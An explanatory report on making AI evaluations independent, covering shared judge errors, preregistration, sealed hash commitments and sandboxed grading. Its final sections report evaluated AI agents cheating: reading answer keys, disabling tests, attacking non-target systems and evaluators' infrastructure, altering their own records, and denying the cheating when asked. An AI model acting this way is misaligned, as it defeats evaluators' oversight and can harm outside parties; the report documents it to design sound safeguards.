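# Independence in the evaluation of AI systems and in predictions checked by other AI

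## What an evaluation has to be independent of

An evaluation of an AI system consists of a set of tasks for the system and a rule for scoring its responses. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a new model is ready for release, governments run them to look for dangerous abilities, and businesses run them before buying a system. Many evaluations measure an ability, such as writing software or answering medical questions. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a system invents facts, or compare a system's predictions with what later happens.

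A good score is evidence of a good system only if a bad system would have scored badly and the public would have heard about the bad score. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing. The system may find the answers instead of working them out, the company that built it may publish the flattering results and withhold the rest, or the program that marks the answers may have picked up the same mistakes as the program that wrote them. A fully independent evaluation would prevent all three problems, but in practice independence comes in degrees.

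### The parts of an evaluation

An imaginary developer wants to know how well its model answers questions about tax law. The model is the *evaluated system*. The developer writes 500 questions, which are the test material. Each question is a test item, the term used in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

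Every question has a correct answer, called the *ground truth*, which a tax lawyer can find in the statutes without consulting any AI model. When a system predicts an event, the ground truth is what actually happened.

Someone then has to compare the system's answers with the ground truth. A few lines of code can do this for multiple-choice questions. Free text needs judgement, and because human graders are slow and expensive, evaluators often use another language model, an *AI judge*. Whether the judge has the lawyer's answer key makes a large difference, because without it the judge can rely only on its own training. The equivalent role for predictions is the *resolver*, the person or AI that decides after the event whether the prediction came true.

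Finally, an evaluation has to be independent of the party that reports the result, which has more choices than an outsider might expect. Evaluators legitimately try different prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, but a developer that tries twenty and reports only the best result has inflated its score. The network's guide recommends tuning on roughly 70 to 80% of the items, reporting results only on the rest, and recording every discarded setting.

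### Training data and the training cutoff

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and filter text from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower datasets, human ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Everything the model processes during both stages is its training data.

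Different companies train their models on some of the same material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and so does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. Models also learn from the output of other models. OpenAI generated training text for GPT-6 Astra with three of its own earlier models, and it also uses third-party models for this.

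Outsiders cannot work out how far two companies' training data overlap. European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker maintained by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Ireland, covers 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that appear to need one and lack it. Most providers name Common Crawl but omit which dated version they used, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

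A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data include nothing. The cutoff matters because a model trained on the test questions or their answers can score well from memory, a fault called contamination. A model cannot, for example, have memorised the result of an election held after its cutoff.

The cutoff date that a developer advertises may be earlier than the end of the model's training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, separately from the training data cutoff. For Claude Opus 5, the reliable date is May 2026, but Anthropic's training summary mentions data from as late as July. An evaluator who goes by the reliable date could therefore wrongly assume that a question about an event in June 2026 is new to the model. The gap is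 wider for an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable date is February 2025 but whose training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro and adds that it may update its models after that date. It is safer to use the latest date that any of the developer's documents give for the training data, although a system with web access can still read about later events.

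### Influence, interest and shared error

Evaluations go wrong through three kinds of dependence, and each needs its own remedy.

*Influence* means that the evaluated system can affect its result by some route other than doing the task. The tax model might open an answer key stored in a neighbouring folder, for example. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives real examples: models search for benchmark answers online, disable software tests that their code fails, and find solution files left in the testing environment. Finding such loopholes has become more common, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because part of post-training rewards outputs that score well, and reading the answer key produces such outputs, a model can do this without any plan to deceive.

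*Interest* means that the evaluator gains from a good result. This can affect the result even if nobody lies. For example, the tax developer might run its test on three sets of questions, find a defect in the set with the lowest score, and never look for defects in the other two. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, acknowledges that a company has the best access to its own material and that internal testing was the more mature practice at the time. But it warns that companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would, and it quotes a submission that calls letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld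 its negative findings. A competitor has the opposite interest, since it gains from a bad result.

*Shared error* means that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a recent law changed a tax threshold, but most web pages still give the old figure. The tax model gives the old figure, and an AI judge that learned from the same pages and has no answer key marks it correct. The score is then too high, even though nobody cheated or stood to gain. Such mistakes come from a *shared prior*, a tendency of models with similar training to favour the same answers. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even on questions that both get wrong, and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at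 0.74 to 0.82.

Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. Suppose the tax developer hands its evaluation to a publicly funded outside body with no stake in the result. That removes the conflict of interest. The outside body then moves the answer key to another machine and cuts the model's internet connection, which removes the obvious routes of influence. To save time, it has an AI judge from a different company mark the 500 free-text answers without the key. The judge learned from much the same web pages as the model, so answers that give the old threshold pass again.

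This case is realistic. The network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, and it expects automated evaluations, often graded by a language model, to be among the first that new evaluators run. It also tells them to compare the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. This comparison would catch the old threshold if the sample includes the question and the human graders look up the law.

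The reverse arrangement also fails. If the developer's own tax lawyers grade every answer against the statutes, shared error mostly disappears, but their employer wants a high score.

### What a second opinion is worth

When an evaluator doubts one checker and asks another, how much the second opinion adds depends on *conditional independence*. Two checkers are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the true answer, one checker's verdict gives no further information about the other's.

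Independence has to be conditional on the true answer, because two good checkers will often agree just by both being right, and that agreement is welcome. The worry is that, among false claims, a mistake by one checker makes a mistake by the other more likely, as is often the case with AI judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this dependence to shared pre-training data, similar architectures and common prompt templates.

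Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each checker is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. A checker then says yes with probability 0.8 if the true answer is yes, and with probability 0.2 if it is no. A single "yes" therefore gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, that the answer is yes.

If a second checker is conditionally independent of the first, their probabilities multiply. Both say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the answer is yes, and with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is no, so their agreement gives odds of 16 to 1.

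Suppose instead that the second checker copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, still with 80% accuracy. If the correct answer is yes and the first checker says yes, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so both say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the correct answer is no and the first checker says yes, the second also says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so both say yes with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The odds drop to 6 to 1. Out of 1,000 false claims, the independent pair would approve 40 and the copying pair 120.

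The independent checkers give the same verdict on 68% of questions, and the copying pair does so on 84%. An evaluator who treats high agreement as a sign of quality would therefore choose the copying pair, even though it is worse.

Literal copying is not necessary. Two models that never see each other's answers produce the same figures if their training leads them into the same mistakes often enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the probability that both accept a given false claim is

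p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When both error rates are 0.2, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of zero gives the 0.04 of the independent pair, and a correlation of 0.5 gives the 0.12 of the copying pair. A correlation of 1 gives 0.20, the error rate of one checker alone, so the second checker adds nothing.

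### Independent and wrong

Independence alone does not make a checker useful. A coin toss is independent of every AI model, but if it matches the first checker's verdict, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Philosophers who study testimony make the same point more generally. As Roche summarises it in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, agreement between witnesses does not by itself raise the probability of what they report, because each witness needs some credibility of their own.

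The table extends the calculation to second checkers of different quality. The first checker is right 80% of the time throughout.

| Second checker | Both say yes if the answer is yes | Both say yes if the answer is no | Odds after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 50% of the time (a coin) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 to 1 |
| Independent, right 60% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 6 to 1 |
| Copies half the time, right 80% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 to 1 |
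| Independent, right 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| Right 95%, and wrong only where the first checker is also wrong | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 to 1 |

An independent checker who is right 60% of the time is worth exactly as much as the half-copier, and one who is right 55% of the time is worth less. The first checker also makes every mistake that the checker in the bottom row makes, so the dependence is as strong as the two error rates allow. But the checker in the bottom row makes so few mistakes that its agreement still counts for as much as that of an independent checker with 80% accuracy.

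Something similar happens with real models. Gorbett and colleagues took 15 openly available language models and compared two ways of judging whether a claim is true: the model's own yes-or-no output, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With pairs of outputs, both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and with pairs of probes, 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples, which the outputs did not use. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have seen no reason to switch to the probes.

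The accuracy of two checkers does not determine how often both will accept a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues point out that if the checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%, the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely. An evaluator therefore needs to know how far the errors coincide as well as each checker's error rate. Neither can be measured from the checkers' verdicts alone, so someone has to establish the ground truth for at least a sample of the items.

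## Registering predictions before the outcome exists

Preregistration is the usual remedy for reporting only the best of several results. Before any results exist, the evaluator writes down the prediction, the test and the scoring rule, and files the document where outsiders can check its date.

Medicine adopted the practice early, and the US registry of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed after a large 2015 project repeated published experiments and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts this history and argues that experiments on AI models now need registration too. It cites early evidence suggesting that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered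 ones.

### What a registration has to fix

Suppose the tax developer wants to show that its new model beats its old one. A usable registration would look something like this.

| What to fix | The tax developer's entry |
|---|---|
| The claim | The new model answers questions on current tax law more accurately than the old one |
| The quantity measured | Share of 500 listed questions on which the model's answer matches the lawyer's key |
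| Prompts and settings | Full text of the prompt, exact model versions, randomness settings, length limit, no web access |
| Exclusions | An unreadable answer gets one retry with the same settings, then counts as wrong; so does a refusal |
| Threshold for success | The new model scores at least 5 percentage points higher |
| If the test breaks down | If more than 10% of answers are unreadable, the developer reports "no result" and publishes the reason |

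Each row removes a choice that could change the score. If a model refuses 50 of the 500 questions and answers 360 of the other 450 correctly, it scores 80% when the developer leaves refusals out and 72% when refusals count as wrong. Both rules are defensible, so the developer should pick one before it knows how many refusals there are. The prompt has to be recorded word for word because small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour, and the exact model version has to be recorded because providers update models without renaming them. If an AI judge marks the answers, Vaccaro's template also fixes the judge's version and prompt.

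In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that a registration should list the models that qualify for a test precisely enough for a third party to decide whether any new model belongs. The same standard works for the other parts of a registration.

A threshold also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tests a program that lists medical research topics likely to grow. A topic counts as a success if its yearly number of publications triples within three years and reaches 100. On past data, 85 of the program's 120 picks succeeded. Random picks from all the topics in the database would have produced 1.8 successes, which makes the program look 47 times better than chance. But the program first narrows the field to a pool of candidates,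 and random picks from that pool would have produced 26.7 successes. Against this fairer baseline, the program is about three times better than chance.

Evaluators easily forget the last row. A test can break down for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and an evaluator who decides afterwards what counts as a breakdown can hide a failed prediction by calling the test broken. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompting methods, registered "premise not met" as a possible result in case no pair of conditions qualified for the comparison.

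The evaluator should disclose how many prompts it tried before registering one. Vaccaro points out that it may have chosen the registered prompt because that prompt happened to give the expected answer.

### Sealing a prediction

Often the evaluator can publish the registration. Sometimes the text should stay secret because the forecast could influence the event, competitors could copy it, or the text contains test questions that would end up in some model's training data. The evaluator can then publish a *commitment*, a code that fixes the text without revealing it. It works in four steps.

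1. The forecaster writes the prediction and its scoring rule in a file and adds a long random string.
2. A hash function, which is a standard mathematical procedure, turns the file into a short code. One common choice, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whatever the length of the file, and changing a single comma gives a completely different code.
3. The forecaster publishes the code and keeps the file, unchanged and secret.
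4. After the event, the forecaster publishes the file. Anyone can run the hash function on it and compare the result with the published code.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of cryptographic certificates for AI models, a commitment must be both *hiding* and *binding*. Hiding means that the code reveals nothing about the text, and binding means that nobody can feasibly produce a second text that fits the same code.

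The random string stops readers from working out the prediction by guessing. Without it, if the file contained only the word "yes", a reader could run the hash function on "yes" and on "no" and see which code matches. Probabilities are also easy to guess. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting contest for AI agents, an agent gives each probability in hundredths of a percent, so a single forecast has only 10,001 possible values, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The contest therefore adds a secret string of 32 bytes. Even the 16 bytes that Gracia uses allow about 3 × 10³⁸ different strings, far too many to try. If the forecaster loses the string, nobody can verify the prediction.

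Whether a published hash binds a predictor to one prediction depends on the hash function. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that a PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the next president. They published a secret document's hash, computed with the older function MD5, and promised to reveal the document after the vote. They did this to demonstrate that MD5 was broken. As the blog Open Query noted at the time, twelve different documents had the same hash, so the cryptographers could wait for the result and reveal the one that matched it.

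The auditing system in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses SHA-256, and the paper lists the function's resistance to collisions, in which different texts produce the same code, as an assumption. A forecaster who must wait years for an outcome can reduce the risk by publishing codes from two different hash functions, since a forger would have to find texts that match under both. Leaving the full text with a registry under embargo avoids the problem.

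### Who can vouch for the date

A matching code shows that the text has not changed since the forecaster computed the code, but not when the forecaster computed it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* prints the code for a registration frozen at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026, but the only record of that time is in the team's private repository. The paper acknowledges that the time is "not independently timestamped". Readers can use the code to check a copy of the registration, but they have to take the team's word that the registration came before the results.

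Many AI researchers register predictions in git, a program that stores the successive versions of a project's files. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes the git timestamp as an "immutable mark", but git takes the date from the user's own computer, and the user can set it to anything or rewrite the project's history later. The order of events is especially hard to verify from outside in this case because the registration files have 14 May 2026 in their names, and the researchers ran both pilot tests and wrote both verdicts within about fifteen minutes that same evening. They may well have done everything in the right order, but an outside timestamp would have shown whether they did, with almost no extra effort.

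| Where the record is | Who supplies the date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A local file or private repository | The evaluator | The evaluator can change both text and date |
| A public code repository | The evaluator's computer, plus the hosting company if the upload was public at the time | The owner can rewrite or delete the history unless others kept copies |
| A third-party registry | The registry | The evaluator may hold other registrations that nobody has seen |
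| A timestamp in a public blockchain | The network of computers that maintains it | The same, and usually nothing links the entry to a person |

A repository that becomes public only when the paper appears belongs in the first row of the table, even if its history looks orderly. A third-party registry is the best default of the four options. Thomas and colleagues used one called AsPredicted. Gracia used OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors codes in the Bitcoin blockchain. But every option in the table lets the evaluator make several predictions and show only one.

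### Thirty-two forecasts, one of them perfect

Five yes/no events have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of results. A forecaster can write one file for each combination, seal them all and timestamp every code. One file is bound to be right about all five events, and the forecaster can open it without mentioning the other 31.

Every check succeeds, because the text matches the code and the code predates the events. A reader who thinks there was only one forecast will be impressed, since tossing coins has only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting all five right. But the forecaster was certain to have a perfect forecast to show.

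During the 2014 football World Cup, a Twitter account that claimed to have proof of corruption at FIFA, football's governing body, seemed to have predicted how the final would go, including the winning goal in extra time. According to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal*, the account had posted many possible outcomes and deleted the wrong ones, so the remaining posts had genuine timestamps from before the match. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explained that the trick works best on a locked account, where nobody sees the wrong guesses before they are deleted. The account was caught because someone had taken a screenshot. The same trick is harder to catch with sealed commitments, because nobody can read the ones that stay closed.

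Choosing the best of many methods has the same effect as choosing the best of many forecasts. Gracia's team had tried many ranking methods, so Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept whichever method scored best by luck. The highest score was 47 successes out of 120, compared with the 26.7 expected from random picks. The program's score of 85 is far above that, but a score of 45 would have meant very little.

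A public list of all commitments would expose a forecaster who seals many forecasts and opens only the correct one. Each entry would give the forecaster's name, the date, a running number and the events covered, while the forecast stays sealed. A reader who sees 32 entries for the same five yes-or-no events would know that they could cover every possible combination of outcomes. The rules should also count any commitment that the forecaster never opens as a failure, because otherwise forecasters could hide their wrong forecasts by leaving them sealed. Gracia follows part of this practice. Lists withdrawn before anyone saw them stay in the blockchain, and a later manifest records each withdrawal. But the manifests are not public, so outsiders cannot yet count the entries.

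Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much repeated attempts can distort an audit in a related case. An organisation has a private test set of 1,000 questions, ten of them defective, and must reveal a random 10% to auditors. With a single draw, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no defective questions. If the organisation can secretly make five draws and show only the best, the chance rises to 88%. In their system, the organisation and the auditors agree on a name for the commitment beforehand, and several independent servers each reject any second commitment under that name. One honest server is enough to prevent the cheating. The auditors also check directly with the servers which commitments are on file, so the organisation cannot abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault.

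A list does not help if one person can appear on it under 32 names. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that creating a new digital identity is free, and they leave it to whoever runs the system to tie each identity to an accountable institution. Ordinary registries have partial defences, according to Thomas and colleagues: AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF, another large registry, makes registrations public after an embargo.

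### Why registration is weaker for models that already exist

Preregistration protects a clinical trial because the data do not exist yet, and a researcher cannot secretly run a thousand-patient trial before registering a prediction. With a released AI model, a researcher can secretly run the test in an afternoon and register the prediction afterwards. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing the test under any one prompt. If the researcher tries 20 prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researcher can then register a prompt that passed and run it again as if for the first time. The answers will be almost the same, because a model on its least random setting gives largely the same output each time it gets the same prompt.

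Results can vary widely with the choices a researcher makes. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction. A researcher could have found three models from different companies that all gave results supporting the preferred conclusion, and presented them as a robustness check.

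Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, have argued that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, since cost no longer discourages people from searching for a good result. Both are right, because cheap reruns make that search more tempting and also make registration easier to fake. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs and to attest that data collection has not begun. This helps honest researchers who might otherwise fool themselves, but Vaccaro concedes that it only makes lying riskier for dishonest ones. Publishing the code does not solve the problem either, because it lets others repeat the final run but does not reveal the abandoned ones.

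Making the test depend on something that nobody has yet works better. This can be a future event, a future model, or a set of questions written after the prediction is registered, such as problems in an invented physics.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a test before the model it will run on exists. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the test on the first eligible model that any company releases. Because that model did not exist at registration, nobody can have tuned a prompt to it. Thomas and colleagues designed this for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. They call it *p-hacking* when a researcher adjusts such an instrument until it gives the desired result.

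To test the idea, they chose two tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher would look for was absent. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a human or an AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. There was no diet or other intervention between the two days, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. A manipulation counted as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

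They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used leading prompts, such as one that described the second day as a follow-up at which healthier choices were likely. Others changed the randomness settings or put ten items in one prompt. Whenever a configuration succeeded on one model, they checked whether it also succeeded on the next model released.

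| | Manipulations that worked on one model | Blocked by the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

Fourteen of the 20 models had already been released when the authors registered their study on 25 March 2026. The next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

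To check that the safeguard against false effects does not also block real ones, the authors resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. They then counted how often an effect detected with one model showed up again with the next. It did so about as often as in a repeat test on the same model. Someone who registered a prediction on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model.

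Waiting for a new model without registering a prediction would not have the same effect. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a false result, so a researcher free to search the new model would often have found one.

### How much the next-model results show

Seven cases are very few, so the interval for six out of seven is wide, from about 49% to 97% (calculated in the same way as those in the table). The count also depends on which model comes "before" Grok 4.20. The authors used GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before they registered and was missing from the registration's list of pilot models. With GPT 5.3, the latest one before it, their data give five out of five. The conclusion stays the same, but the registration, though careful, didn't specify which model to use.

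The thresholds are a bigger problem. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so a model with no bias could easily reach the 53% threshold. Thomas and colleagues say statistical significance at the usual 5% level would require a rate of 59%. Only two of the 44 successful manipulations in the food-diary task reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In their full table of results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration passed the threshold in the food-diary task, compared with 27% of configurations that had just succeeded on the previous model. An earlier success therefore made almost no difference to the chance of another, which suggests that many of the 44 were flukes rather than the result of an effective prompt. Two of the configurations used the same prompt and differed only in a secondary randomness setting, which should hardly matter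 because the main one was already at zero. Yet the next model blocked five of five manipulations with one configuration and only two of seven with the other.

In the peer-review task, by contrast, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had just succeeded on the previous model. Some manipulations therefore probably carried over.

Catching flukes is valuable because p-hacking consists largely of finding and reporting them. There is much less evidence that the method would stop a prompt that reliably pushes most models in the same direction. Models share priors, so a prompt that exploits a shared prior should still work on a later model. The method also appears weaker against more determined cheats. When the researcher registers the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that has succeeded most often so far, the block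 rate can fall to about 60%. When only one company's models are eligible, it can fall to about 50%, although that figure rests on even fewer cases. A registration should therefore name several companies.

The method also cannot test a claim about one particular model. If the tax developer says that its current model is right 85% of the time, that model has to be tested on new questions, because testing the next model would not check the claim. The method does suit the selection of AI judges. An evaluator can try several judges and choose a lenient one as easily as they can choose a favourable prompt, and committing to the first eligible judge released after the registration would prevent that.

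### Ledgers that include the failures

After the test, the evaluator should publish every registered prediction next to its result. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a good example. Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates in nine evaluations. They explored one part of the data freely, then wrote down 13 expected outcomes for the other part, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if a prediction failed. They scored that second part only once.

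Nine outcomes came out exactly as specified, one did so partly, and three did not. Four entries, slightly simplified, show the range.

| Prediction | Registered expectation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' descriptions of themselves barely match their behaviour | Correlation of at most 0.17 | 0.03 | Held |
| Predictions from simulated scenarios improve if the scenario writer sees the real test items | A gain clearly above zero | −0.01 (interval −0.11 to 0.09) | Failed |
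| Larger models describe themselves no better than smaller ones | An advantage below 0.05 | 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17) | Weakened |
| Some evaluations leave more room for self-knowledge than others | Two named evaluations highest, two lowest | Both lowest correct, one of the highest wrong | Partly held |

In the third entry, the estimate of 0.02 was below the limit, but the interval extends to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar downgraded their own claim because the data cannot rule out an advantage larger than 0.05. Many papers would have reported from the same estimate that size makes no difference.

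The ledger also has weaknesses. The registration is in the authors' own repository, and most of the data came from models that anyone could query, so readers have to trust that the authors scored the second part only once. Some limits were also generous because the authors set them by adding a margin of 0.10 to the value they had already seen, which makes a high pass rate less meaningful.

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports more failures. It follows small language models as they learn grammatical rules during training and then lose them. Of its 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. Li and Sreedhar set the conditions for "unscoreable" in advance, which made it harder to use such a large category to hide failures. The conditions also excluded at least one apparent success. In that experiment, they edited the training text to destroy a rule,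 and the rule disappeared as predicted, but they did not count the result because the edit had also damaged unrelated abilities.

A single prediction failed outright in Fukushima (2026), *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, which simulates groups of 32 AI agents that read each other's messages and try to settle whether a claim is true. Fukushima registered a prediction, calculated from measurements of single agents, that a group could no longer get stuck on the wrong answer if each agent read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average. In 1,414 simulated discussions, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, even when 75% of the agents began with the right answer. Fukushima states in the abstract that "the prediction failed" and traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which had tilted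 the agents towards one answer before they read any messages. Because this explanation came after the results, it needed its own test. On a second model, predictions that took the wording of eight claims into account matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions.

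## Keeping the evaluated system from influencing its own result

Registration limits what an evaluator can do with a result, but the evaluated system can still sometimes change its score without getting better at the task. It can do this in four main ways, each of which needs its own precaution.

| Channel | Example | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Access to answers or grading code | The tax model opens the lawyer's answer key, or edits the program that marks its answers | The key and the grading program are on a machine the model cannot reach, and grading starts after the model has stopped |
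| Recognition that a test is under way | The model admits uncertainty more often because it suspects that someone is checking | The evaluator measures how behaviour changes with the signs of a test, and compares it with real use |
| Text that sways the judge | The model adds that a tax lawyer has confirmed its answer, and the AI judge believes it | The judge has the key and sees only the part of the answer it has to mark |
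| Action on the predicted event | The model publishes a forecast that many people will claim a new tax relief, and people claim it because of the forecast | Nobody reads the forecast before the outcome, or the event is one that the system cannot affect |

### Answers and grading code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cybersecurity tasks that require breaking into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks of the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI takes this as a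 sign that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

A configuration error made one task impossible. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 tried to fool the automated scorer, altered some of their own records and attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. When a system can reach the scorer, it may pass by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. If it can also edit its records, a clean record does not rule out tampering.

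A safer arrangement keeps the work and the grading apart.

1. The evaluator gives the system a closed-off working environment, called a sandbox, with the questions and the permitted tools but neither the key nor the grading program.
2. A program outside the sandbox records every command and answer. The system cannot edit this record.
3. When the system finishes or runs out of time, the evaluator shuts it down.
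4. The evaluator copies the answers, and nothing else, to a separate grading machine that has no connection back to the sandbox.
5. The grading program marks the copy. Before accepting the score, the evaluator searches the outside record for forbidden actions.

Shutting the system down first also prevents it from trying one answer after another until something passes.

Software tasks need extra care because the answer is a program that the evaluator has to run. If the program runs where the answer key is stored, it could read the key, which the system could not do. The evaluator should run the program in a second sandbox that contains only the inputs, and compare the outputs with the key elsewhere. If the grading relies on software tests, the evaluator should use its own original copies and discard any that were in the system's sandbox.

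The outside record matters because a system's own account is poor evidence. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating too. AISI used a language model to search the records but treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Staff also read the records behind every capability result AISI publishes.

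Isolation makes a test less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because real attackers have it, but in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For many subjects a compromise works. The tax developer, for example, could give its model a saved copy of the statutes instead of the live web.

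### Comparing open and sealed grading

An evaluator can estimate how much a score depends on access to the grader by running the same system on the same tasks twice, once with the grading program inside the sandbox and once with it on a separate machine. The run with the grader inside the sandbox should take place in a disposable environment with nothing valuable that the system could reach.

Suppose a system passes 148 of 200 tasks (74%) with open grading and 122 (61%) with sealed grading. It passes 34 tasks only with open grading and 8 only with sealed grading. Some differences are expected because results vary from run to run, but the gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 19, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evaluator should read the records of the 34 tasks the system passed only with open grading.

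The gap can appear even without cheating, because a system will do worse if sealing the grading program also removes the practice tests it uses to check its code. Both versions should therefore include the same practice tests.

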